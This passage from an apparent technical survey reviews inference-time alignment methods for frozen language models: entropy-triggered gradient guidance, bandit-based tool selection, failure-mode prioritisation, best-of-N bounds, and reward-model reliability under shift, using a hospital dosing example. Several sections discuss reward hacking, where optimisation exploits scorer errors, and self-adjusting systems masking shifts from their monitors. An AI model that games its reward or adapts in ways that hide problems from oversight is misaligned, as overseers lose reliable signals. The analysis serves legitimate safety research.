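where p_j is the base model's probability for token j. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. GGRO intervenes when H exceeds a threshold, which Lin and Zhang set to 1.5 for safety and helpfulness and 2.0 for reasoning. With natural logarithms, 1.5 is the entropy of a choice between about 4.5 equally likely tokens.

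These high-entropy points divide the reply into segments. GGRO writes a segment by taking the top token at each step until the entropy next crosses the threshold. It then asks which first token would have led to a higher reward. Trying every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, so it uses the gradient of the reward model. A single backward pass gives a number g_j for each token j, which estimates how much the reward would rise if j stood at the start of the segment. GGRO picks the token with the highest g_j, called a nudging token, and writes the segment again from there. It repeats this up to eight times and keeps the version with the highest reward. (The published formula has a minus sign before the gradient, which taken literally would select the token expected to lower the reward most. It is probably a misprint, given the stated aim.)

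Lin and Zhang tested two sizes of Llama model, each with its own reward model. The unsafe replies in the table are responses to harmful requests in a setup that makes compliance more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded helpfulness.

| Test | 8B unguided | 8B best-of-64 | 8B GGRO | 3B unguided | 3B best-of-64 | 3B GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies (%) | 54.0 | 34.3 | 26.2 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 59.4 |
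| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | 6.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Helpfulness (out of 10) | 8.03 | 8.67 | 8.75 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions (%) | 84.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder questions (%) | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 44.6 |

The safety result on the larger model is the only big improvement over best-of-64. On helpfulness, Gemini preferred GGRO's reply 45.3% of the time and best-of-64's 44.7%. GGRO was faster on long answers, taking 367 minutes for a hundred MMLU-Pro questions compared with 1,293 for best-of-64, but it was slower on short conversational replies.

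An ablation on the larger model shows how much the gradient contributes. Without it, GGRO draws several versions of each segment from the base model and keeps the best. This alone cut unsafe replies from 54% to 38%, and the nudging tokens cut them further to 26%. On MMLU-Pro, the gradient added only 1.1 percentage points, or about two of the 210 questions. Sampling the nudging token from the gradient-based probabilities gave worse results than always taking the most probable one, which suggests that the gradients are noisy.

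The obvious weakness is that GGRO intervenes only when the model is uncertain, so it misses confident mistakes. Suppose the assistant has confused the two drugs and gives the wrong dose a probability of 95%. Even if the other 5% is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy is only about 0.74, which is too low to trigger GGRO. GGRO can also use computation on choices that don't matter, because a model may be uncertain when several wordings are equally good.

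Lin and Zhang varied the threshold on 100 harmful requests, though they didn't test confident errors separately. Lowering it from 1.5 to 0.5 raised the share of nudging tokens from 9.7% to 16.2% but reduced unsafe replies only from 26% to 25%. Raising it to 2.0 brought unsafe replies back up to 38%. Some of the unsafe replies that remained at 0.5 may be confident errors, or the reward model may have scored the unsafe text too highly, or all eight versions may have been unsafe. Intervening more often doesn't help much in any of these cases.

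Developers also have to tune the threshold, and the right value for safety differed from the one for reasoning. They can find the right value when they have a benchmark for the failure, but they don't have one for a new failure. Lin and Zhang present GGRO as a response to distribution drift, but their benchmarks are fixed and their reward models already cover harmful content. If the reward model can't distinguish the two painkillers, GGRO could stop at the right token and still nudge towards the wrong dose.

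### OLIVIA: learning from the results of actions

An agent that uses tools gets a different kind of evidence, because its actions often visibly work or fail. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) uses this evidence to change which tool a frozen language model picks. (These are not the Yu and Wu who devised the caution penalty.) The agents follow the ReAct pattern, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats.

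Just before the model outputs its next action, its last layer produces a hidden state u, a vector that encodes the task and everything done so far. The frozen model scores each action by multiplying u by a fixed vector for that action. OLIVIA replaces this fixed vector with θ_a, which it can update. Choosing an action then becomes a linear bandit problem, the same kind of problem as learning a user's weights from feedback, except that each action has its own weights.

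For each action a, OLIVIA stores a matrix A_a and a vector b_a, and computes θ_a = A_a⁻¹b_a. The matrix starts as the identity. The vector starts as the average of the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) for the tool's name, so the agent begins with some idea of what each tool is for. After the agent uses action a in state u and gets feedback r, the update is

A_a ← A_a + u uᵀ  and  b_a ← b_a + r u

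This is a least-squares fit of past feedback, with a penalty for moving away from the starting vector. Only the chosen action's numbers change. To make sure that the agent also tries the others, OLIVIA picks the action with the highest

θ_a · u + α √(uᵀ A_a⁻¹ u)

The second term is an exploration bonus, which measures uncertainty in much the same way as PReF does when it chooses comparisons.

For example, suppose the hospital's assistant can use a web search or look a drug up in the hospital's formulary, its list of approved medicines. Let u be the single number 1 for questions about doses, and let α be 0.5. The search starts with an estimate of 0.6 and the formulary with 0.4. Each gets a bonus of 0.5, so they score 1.1 and 0.9. The agent tries the search, which returns the wrong drug, so r is 0. The search's estimate falls to 0.3 and its bonus to 0.35, which lowers its score to 0.65. Next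 time the agent uses the formulary, which still scores 0.9. If that works, the formulary's estimate rises to 0.7 and its score to 1.05, and it stays the first choice.

Yu and colleagues ran OLIVIA on four sets of tool-use tasks with two frozen models. The table gives F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that the agent chose. CLIN, an earlier method, keeps written notes from past tasks and adds them to the prompt.

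| Model and method | ToolBench | TaskBench | TaskBench-MM | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ReAct only | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-4B, CLIN | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.307 |
| Qwen3-4B, OLIVIA | 0.585 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B, ReAct only | 0.386 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.281 |
| Mistral-7B, CLIN | 0.394 | 0.193 | 0.127 | 0.324 |
| Mistral-7B, OLIVIA | 0.420 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.352 |

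OLIVIA came first in seven of the eight comparisons, though most scores are still low. A simpler bandit did worse in all eight than ReAct, which does no learning. The bandit's scores were identical for the two language models, so it evidently didn't use their hidden states. Much of OLIVIA's advantage therefore seems to come from information already in the frozen model.

One of the paper's examples gives a sense of how fast the agent adapts. The task was to shorten a web link and suggest domain names. When it came up third in the stream, the agent tried six tools for films, television and video, all wrong. When it came up again as task 935, the agent still tried three film and television tools before finding all three correct ones. A ward that wants a dosing error fixed this week may not be able to wait for 900 tasks.

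The feedback in these experiments was also better than most deployments could provide. After every step, the system compared the chosen tool with a list of the correct ones and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A hospital has no such list, and it may learn only at the end of a conversation that something went wrong. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, F1 was 0.536 with feedback after every step and 0.323 with feedback only at the end.

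Nothing changed over time in these tests either, because the researchers shuffled the tasks. OLIVIA's update never discounts old feedback, so it would be slow to react if a good tool became unreliable. Suppose the formulary lookup has worked 100 times on dose questions, then starts failing because nobody updated it for the new drug. Its estimate falls to 0.5 only after about 100 failures, though the agent may switch earlier if another tool scores higher. Discounting past feedback by a factor of 0.9 per use would cut this to seven failures but make the estimates noisier, as with discounted preferences.

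### Shifting effort among known types of failure

Sometimes developers have already found several kinds of error and can't work on all of them at once. *Learning What to Fail On* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Kazoom, in which a bandit learns which kinds to prioritize. The errors come from RoBERTa-base, a classifier with 125 million parameters, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

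Each round begins with a language model writing new test sentences. The system keeps those that the classifier gets wrong, provided that three larger language models all agree on the correct label. It then groups similar errors into clusters, or failure modes, such as mistakes with negation or with numbers. For each cluster, a small network called the policy reads a summary that includes the cluster's size, the classifier's uncertainty and the results of choosing similar clusters before. Its output is the probability of including that cluster in the next round of training. The classifier trains on a mixture of the selected errors and ordinary examples, and the policy receives the reward

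G = (gain on hard examples) − β_f (loss on ordinary examples) − β_c (share of the data budget used)

where β_f and β_c set how much the two penalties matter. Every cluster chosen in a round gets the same G, so a useless cluster can take credit for a useful one's effect. Scoring each cluster separately would mean retraining the classifier once per cluster.

On SNLI, a standard test set for natural language inference, accuracy rose from 88.48% to 92.60%. Kazoom and colleagues also replaced the learned policy with other ways of choosing clusters.

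| How the system chose which errors to train on | SNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 88.48 |
| Random clusters | 89.70 |
| Clusters where the classifier was most uncertain | 90.45 |
| Clusters with the highest training loss | 91.02 |
| Policy frozen after the first round | 91.20 |
| Policy updated every round | 92.60 |
| Best clusters, found by retraining on each one | 93.40 |

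Updating the policy in every round accounts for 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gain, and this part matters most for failures that change. The uncertainty rule, which uses entropy as GGRO does, beat random choice by only 0.75 points. This suggests that the errors a model is least sure about aren't necessarily the ones most worth fixing. It doesn't test how well entropy detects errors, because every cluster here consists of errors.

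*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the headline accuracy of 92.60% on SNLI, and its figures for two other test sets also match the later ones to two decimal places. Its abstract describes the same generation and checking of hard examples but mentions no bandit, so the 92.60% can't by itself show what the bandit adds. The match is also hard to reconcile with ablations in which every practical alternative to the updated policy scored lower. The evidence for the bandit comes from those ablations, but the published table gives a single figure for each, with no error bars.

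The study also retrains the classifier in every round, so it supports adapting the selector but provides no evidence for leaving the underlying model unchanged. With a frozen generator, the hospital might build ten scorers for ten known faults and, if it could run only three on each reply, use a bandit to learn which three to run. That would need its own test, because steering away from an error during generation may work less well than training on it. In automated safety testing, a bandit can similarly choose among a fixed set of test generators, as in *Red-Bandit* (2025).

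### A signal and a fix

All three methods need something that detects the failure. GGRO uses entropy, OLIVIA uses a list of correct tools, and the failure-mode bandit uses three larger models that must identify the right answer when the classifier doesn't. None of these would reliably catch a wrong dose stated confidently for a drug that came out last month. Larger models may lack the same information, and a model can be unreliable when checking its own work.

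The hospital could have a pharmacist check a sample of replies, but rare failures take many checks to notice. Suppose 1% of replies normally contain a dosing error, and the new drug raises this to 3%. A pharmacist who checks 100 replies and raises the alarm at three or more errors has a 42% chance of missing the change, and an 8% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. Checking only replies that mention recently approved drugs would do much better, but the hospital would first have to suspect that new drugs are the problem.

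The methods also need a working response to be available already. GGRO can choose only among continuations that the frozen model can write, and the failure-mode bandit can choose only among errors that the larger models label correctly. OLIVIA is likewise limited by its tools. If neither the search nor the formulary has the new drug's dose, the estimates for both fall towards zero, and the agent keeps using whichever currently has the higher estimate.

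## What breaks under distribution shift

Changing the sampling weights can't produce a suitable reply if none of the samples is suitable, just as an agent can't find a new drug's dose by switching between tools that all lack it. Suppose the hospital wants replies that a twelve-year-old could follow, but the base model writes one only once in 1,000 tries. A set of 100 samples then has a 9.5% chance of containing a suitable reply, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

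The scorer also has to recognise the reply. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-N for a scorer that simply passes or fails each reply. Let p be the share of suitable replies. If the scorer passes all of them, along with a fraction α of the unsuitable ones, the accuracy is

[1 − (1−q)^N] · p/q  where  q = p + (1−p)α

Suppose a fraction p = 0.001 of sampled replies are suitable, and the reward model wrongly passes a fraction α = 0.01 of the unsuitable ones. Best-of-100 then returns a suitable reply 6.1% of the time. Increasing N can't raise this above p/q, or 9.1%, where q is the fraction of all replies that pass, because about ten unsuitable replies pass along with each suitable one.

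Changing the prompt can do more than adding samples. If "use simple words" raises the share of suitable replies to 5%, 100 samples contain at least one 99.4% of the time, and the same scorer can reach 84% accuracy. Guidance at each token can also make rare replies more common, because it changes the probabilities before the system samples. But to give a one-in-1,000 reply an even chance, it has to multiply the odds by about 1,000, and it does the same for any unsuitable reply with the same score. Neither guidance nor an instruction about style supplies facts that the model never learned. For a drug approved last month, the hospital has to put the dose in the prompt or retrain the model.

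### How coverage limits every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much true reward a method can lose when its scorer is imperfect. (This is Audrey Huang, not the Huang who gave the talk on decoding speed.) In their framework, a method can draw replies from the base model and see each one's probability and proxy reward r̂, but not its true reward r*. The loss is the average true reward of a comparison policy π*, such as one that always gives the best reply, minus that of the method's own replies. It depends on two quantities:

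C = E_{y∼π*}[π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)]  and  ε² = E_{y∼π0}[(r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y))²]

A larger C means worse coverage. C is 1 if π* is the base model, and 1,000 if π* always returns one particular reply that the base model writes once in 1,000 tries. ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the base model's replies, so errors on rare replies barely affect it. A scorer that is exactly right on 999 replies in 1,000 and wrong by a full point on the other has an ε² of only 0.001.

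Huang and colleagues prove that every method has problems on which it loses at least ¼ε√C. For ε = 0.01, that loss is about 0.01 at C = 20 and 0.08 at C = 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and the loss can be smaller if the scorer happens to be accurate on the rare replies. More sampling doesn't lower the bound, but a more accurate scorer or a base model with better coverage does.

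Best-of-N can do much worse than this bound, because its loss can grow in proportion to ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose the scorer correctly gives most replies a reward of e, but a fraction 1/N of replies have a true reward of 0 and the scorer rates them slightly above e. The average squared error, ε², is then about e²/N, so e is about ε√N. Best-of-N draws at least one of these worthless replies about 63% of the time and returns it, so its average loss is about 0.63ε√N. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.06 at N = 100 and 0.32 at N = 2,500.

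The problem that causes the worst-case loss differs for each N. For one fixed scorer, the loss in this example levels off at e as N grows. Huang and colleagues prove that, even with good coverage, best-of-N can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) whatever N is chosen, while the general bound is proportional to ε. A small sample may miss the good replies, and a large one includes more replies that the scorer misjudges.

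### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that limits how far a high score can raise a reply's probability. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the distribution

p(y|x) = π0(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x,y) − c)/β)

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and a larger β means more caution. This distribution maximises the average proxy reward minus (β/2)(C_p − 1), where C_p is the coverage coefficient of p itself. The penalty therefore replaces the KL penalty behind the tilted distribution. A reply's multiplier grows in proportion to its score above c, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially.

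The difference matters most for rare, overrated replies. Suppose 999 replies in 1,000 are fine and score 0.5, while the other one scores 1 by mistake. Best-of-1,000 returns the mistake 63% of the time, and the tilted distribution at λ = 10 gives it a probability of 13%. At the same penalty coefficient, β = 0.1, the pessimistic distribution gives it a probability of 0.6%.

However, the algorithm would also give the rare reply only a 0.6% chance if it were the one the hospital wanted. To return that reply every time, β would have to fall to 0.0005, and at that setting the algorithm would also return it every time when it was a mistake. Pessimism protects against a bad scorer, as HedgeTune and the caution penalty do, but it doesn't make poor coverage easier to overcome.

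To sample from this distribution, the algorithm draws N replies and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through the replies one by one, accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. For rewards between 0 and 1, this takes on the order of 1/β draws, while the same procedure can take on the order of exp(1/β) draws for the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1, that is about 10 draws compared with 22,000.

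With enough samples, the loss is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which matches the lower bound apart from the constant. For a fixed β, drawing more samples never raises the loss above this guarantee, so developers can make N as large as their budget allows. But the best β depends on C and ε, which the hospital doesn't know, and both can change when the objective does.

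The experiments used mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, first for pessimism and then for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9, −5.6 | −0.7, −5.6 | 3.4, 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | 5.6, 4.1 | 14.3, 7.6 | 18.4, 15.4 |
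| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | 12.0, 12.1 | 24.5, 25.4 | 41.5, 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | 12.4, 13.1 | 21.1, 16.2 | 26.7, 21.7 |

Pessimism does better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences aren't statistically significant. The researchers also chose the best β for pessimism while keeping N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which favours pessimism. They suspect that tasks with simple right or wrong answers suit best-of-N unusually well. In their theory, best-of-N comes close to the lower bound when the largest ratio π*/π0 for any reply is small, and in such tasks this ratio is no larger than its average, C. The clearest gain is with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than the base model and pessimism didn't.

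### Objectives that no scorer measures

Good coverage doesn't help if the scorers measure the wrong things. Suppose the hospital has scorers for brevity and formality, and factual accuracy becomes the goal. The new true reward is

r_new(x,y) = w·φ(x,y) + g(x,y)

where φ contains the two existing scores and g is the part they don't measure. If two replies have the same scores, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so

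q(y₁|x) / q(y₂|x) = π0(y₁|x) / π0(y₂|x)

for every w and every λ. Take two equally short and formal replies, one with the correct dose and one with ten times the correct dose. If the base model writes the wrong one three times as often, so will the guided model.

The existing scores can help a little if they correlate with accuracy. Suppose half of the base model's replies are short and half are long, and 40% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones are accurate. Penalising short replies then raises accuracy from 50% to at most 60%, but the ward gets longer replies. Raising accuracy further requires a scorer that can distinguish accurate long replies from inaccurate ones.

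Learning the weights from feedback doesn't reveal that the scores omit accuracy. When two replies have equal scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% chance of either choice for any weights w, even if the staff always choose the accurate reply. More comparisons only make the estimated weights for brevity and formality more precise. PReF would never select a pair with equal scores for comparison, because its uncertainty measure is zero when the score difference d is zero.

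Developers can test for a missing objective by asking people to judge these pairs. If two nurses independently judge 20 pairs with equal scores and agree on 18, they are very likely responding to something that φ leaves out, since random choices would agree that often only about 0.02% of the time. The hospital can then add a scorer for it, such as a program that compares each dose with the formulary, while keeping the generator frozen. An instruction to "be accurate", amplified as in OPAD, is a weaker substitute because it favours text that the model associates with accuracy, whether or not the dose is right.

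### Scorers on unfamiliar prompts

A scorer for the right objective may still work poorly on new prompts, unfinished replies or text that guidance has changed. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models respond to what a prompt asks for. It contains 1,097 sets of four replies to the same question, which differ in formality, conciseness and three other qualities. For each reply, a language model wrote a prompt that only that reply fits. In one set, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

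Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 69.97% at choosing between two replies, where guessing gives 50%, and 49.27% at picking the right reply out of four, where guessing gives 25%. A reward model therefore may not reliably favor brief or formal replies when a user requests them. These figures come from demanding prompts and don't measure how much accuracy falls from ordinary ones.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment that measured how much a reward model's accuracy fell under distribution shift. The model was 72.3% accurate on familiar prompts and replies. Translating the prompts into other languages reduced this to 70.29%, while replacing some words in the replies with random ones reduced it to 65.69%. Changing the replies lowered accuracy more than changing the prompts, although random words are cruder than anything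 guidance is likely to produce.

Reweighting the scorers helps only if at least one of them is still reliable on the new prompts. If none is, lowering λ or N limits the damage. Developers need some correct judgments on the new prompts to find out which case applies.

### Scorers on unfinished replies

Methods that score partial replies during generation depend on the scorer's accuracy on openings. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of replies that people had ranked and cut both off after the same number of tokens. Reward models for complete replies scored the opening of the preferred reply higher in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

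Some of this disagreement arises because a good reply can start badly, so even a scorer that judged the text so far perfectly could be poor at predicting the quality of the full reply. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged the openings, their preferences matched the ranking of the full replies less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50.

Two other measurements are more encouraging. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) divides replies into blocks and finds that the correlation between partial and final scores rises from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. The rank correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.84, so about 71% of pairs are in their final order after one block and 92% after three. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the score of the first 100 tokens correlates at 0.81 with the final score, but that figure includes replies shorter than 100 tokens, for which the two scores are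 identical.

These correlations measure only how closely a scorer's early scores match its later ones, which may also be wrong. They may also be high partly because some prompts get high scores whatever the reply, which doesn't help a system choose between two openings for the same prompt. The first correlation also comes from only 50 prompts. Still, the evidence suggests using longer blocks or applying less guidance at the start. Changing the reward weights won't help if every scorer is unreliable on short openings. Xie and colleagues instead retrained the scorer on truncated replies, which raised grades from GPT-4 by 3.6% to 10.3% across their tasks.

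### Scorers on guided text

A scorer's accuracy on ordinary samples may not predict its accuracy on guided text, because of the winner's curse. The closest measurements of this effect come from reinforcement learning, which also shifts output towards high scores but does so by changing the model's parameters.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes reward hacking in such training to a distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting model's replies but then has to score replies from a model that moves further from the starting one with each update. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model every few updates, giving more weight to comparisons between replies that the current model would be likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat. A guided system could reweight its old comparisons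 in the same way, provided that each reply's probability under the original model is available and that a few comparisons don't end up with nearly all the weight.

Some evidence also suggests that a scorer can remain reliable under the shift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a language model judge while Qwen3-1.7B trained on its scores. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the judge ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. However, the questions had definite answers, and an average over a gradually changing model is an easier test than best-of-1,000, which selects for the scorer's largest mistakes.

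Gradient guidance can also shift the reward model's inputs. With some diffusion language models, the system feeds the reward model a blend of the possible tokens' embeddings so that gradients can pass through it. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely, the reward model gets the midpoint between their embeddings, which matches no word it saw in training. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* that scores for such blends are unreliable, but their analysis assumes this rather than proving it.

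EntRGi mixes the blend of token embeddings with the embedding of one sampled token. The sampled token's share is the entropy H divided by log K, where K is the vocabulary size. EntRGi reportedly outperforms a method that always uses the sampled token. But if two words in a vocabulary of 50,000 each have probability one half, the sampled token's share is only 6%, so the reward model's input is still nearly the midpoint between their embeddings.

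### When the base model changes

Suppose the hospital replaces its base model with a newer one. A scorer that reads finished text can score any model's replies, but its accuracy may change because the new model writes different replies and ε is an average over them. The best N and λ may change for the same reason.

Value functions depend on the old model more directly, because they predict the final reward if that model finishes the reply. Suppose the old model completed "The usual dose is" correctly 60% of the time, and the new one does so 95% of the time. The value of this opening rises from 0.60 to 0.95, although the hospital's criteria for a good reply haven't changed. RMOD's old value functions would steer the new model away from an opening that has become much safer.

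DeRa's ratio of a fine-tuned model to its own base, π_1/π_0, also stores a reward. The hospital can apply this ratio to a new model by sampling from π_new · (π_1/π_0)^s, but it has to keep both old models. If it replaced π_0 with π_new, the new model would cancel out at s = 1, leaving only π_1. Rewards stored this way also seem sensitive to which model wrote the text. The survey reports that the accuracy of reward models implied by DPO fell by up to 7% on replies from a different model.

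Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, tested this kind of transfer on flow models for images and video. (This is Xin Xie, not the Bin Xie who studied unfinished replies.) Flow models resemble diffusion models but learn a velocity, which gives the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move towards a clean one. The method, AlignGraft, takes a small model before and after reinforcement learning and adds the difference to a larger, frozen model's velocity:

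v = v_large + s(v_small,tuned − v_small)

With a 2.5-billion-parameter pair trained on the GenEval reward, the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large improved from 0.68 to 0.90 on GenEval, compared with 0.93 for the small tuned model. Its score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.28 to 0.91. The large model also improved on measures that weren't used as the training reward. A pair trained on PickScore, a model of human preferences, raised its score on a different preference model from 0.307 to 0.336, above the small tuned model's 0.332.

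The transfer requires all three models to share a latent space (the compressed form in which they represent images), text encoders and a way of adding noise. Xie and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for a single noise level or sampling step. It is approximate over a whole image because it uses the small pair's estimate of future reward in place of the large model's. Reusing an old value function has the same weakness, which matters less when the two models produce similar images at each step.

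Increasing the strength s helped only up to a point. In a plot of six rewards, five rose and then fell, while the score for legible text levelled off. Preference and composition scores peaked at strengths of about 2 to 4. The paper's main text states that every reward eventually falls, but an appendix describes the measured reward still rising as the images deteriorate.

The discrepancy matters because the two patterns suggest different causes. If the reward keeps rising while the images get worse, the cause is reward hacking. If the reward itself falls, the guidance has probably pushed the images into a region where the small pair's difference no longer points towards higher reward. The sample images show garish colours with the PickScore pair and plain white backgrounds with the GenEval pair. Lowering s helps in both cases, but no value of s makes a pair usable with a model that has a different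 latent space.

### When adaptation interferes with its own alarm

A system that keeps adjusting itself needs a way to detect harmful adjustments. An obvious signal is the error that already drives the adjustments, such as how badly the current weights predict the staff's choices. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this design for forecasting in *The Premise Is the Problem*. Frozen models predicted the next 96 values of series such as electricity use and weather, and a small adapter learned from past errors to correct the forecasts.

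The monitor makes a series of bets that the errors are changing. It starts with a wealth of 1 and ranks each new error against the earlier ones. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, then every rank is equally likely and the bets are fair. Someone who makes fair bets without borrowing has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, it should therefore raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs, however long they last.

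Overlapping forecasts break this assumption. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so one surprising value raises 96 error scores in a row, and the monitor counts it as new evidence each time. If the errors at different times are independent, two scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96−k)/96, which is 0.99 for consecutive scores. Han and colleagues simulated 60 runs in which nothing changed and the error scores used the true parameters. The standard version of the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 runs when the forecasts shared no targets, and in 58 or 59 when the targets overlapped.

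Using only every 96th score removes the overlap, which restores the guarantee if the error scores use the true parameters. The proof doesn't cover an adapter that is still learning, and learning alone can cause false alarms. In a separate simulation with no drift, the adapter's improving estimate of the noise set off the alarm in all 60 runs, and fixing that estimate cut this to between 1 and 3. On the real series, the frozen models' errors also triggered alarms in all 45 runs, because real forecast errors tend to persist.

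Adaptation can also hide a lasting shift in the data from a detector that monitors the adapter's errors. The adapter adjusted to the shift within 96 steps, and the detector raised no alarm in any of 45 runs. When applied to the frozen model's errors instead, the same detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs with a shift and in none of the 45 matching runs without one. The absence of an alarm didn't mean that the adapter was useful, either. When feedback arrived as late as it would in practice, the adapter's forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. Responding to an alarm could also do harm. On the weather data, resetting the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty made its errors explode with two of the three forecasting models.

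None of these experiments involved a generator, so applying their results to guided generation is an inference. The near-certain false alarms depend on extreme overlap, which replies to unrelated prompts don't have. But scores for successive blocks of one reply share all the earlier text, and several choices by one nurse about one patient aren't independent.

The risk that adaptation will hide real changes seems more likely to carry over from forecasting to generation. If the staff begin to favour confident replies with wrong doses, the system will adjust its weights until it predicts their choices again, and its error rate will return to normal. Unlike a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather, a guided system also influences which replies people see and rate.

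A fixed baseline would make such changes easier to detect. The hospital could answer a random 2% of requests with its original settings and have a pharmacist grade those replies alongside a random sample of adapted ones, counting each conversation once. If both sets of grades fell, the likely cause would be a change in the requests or the drugs. If only the adapted replies' grades fell, the likely cause would be the adaptation.
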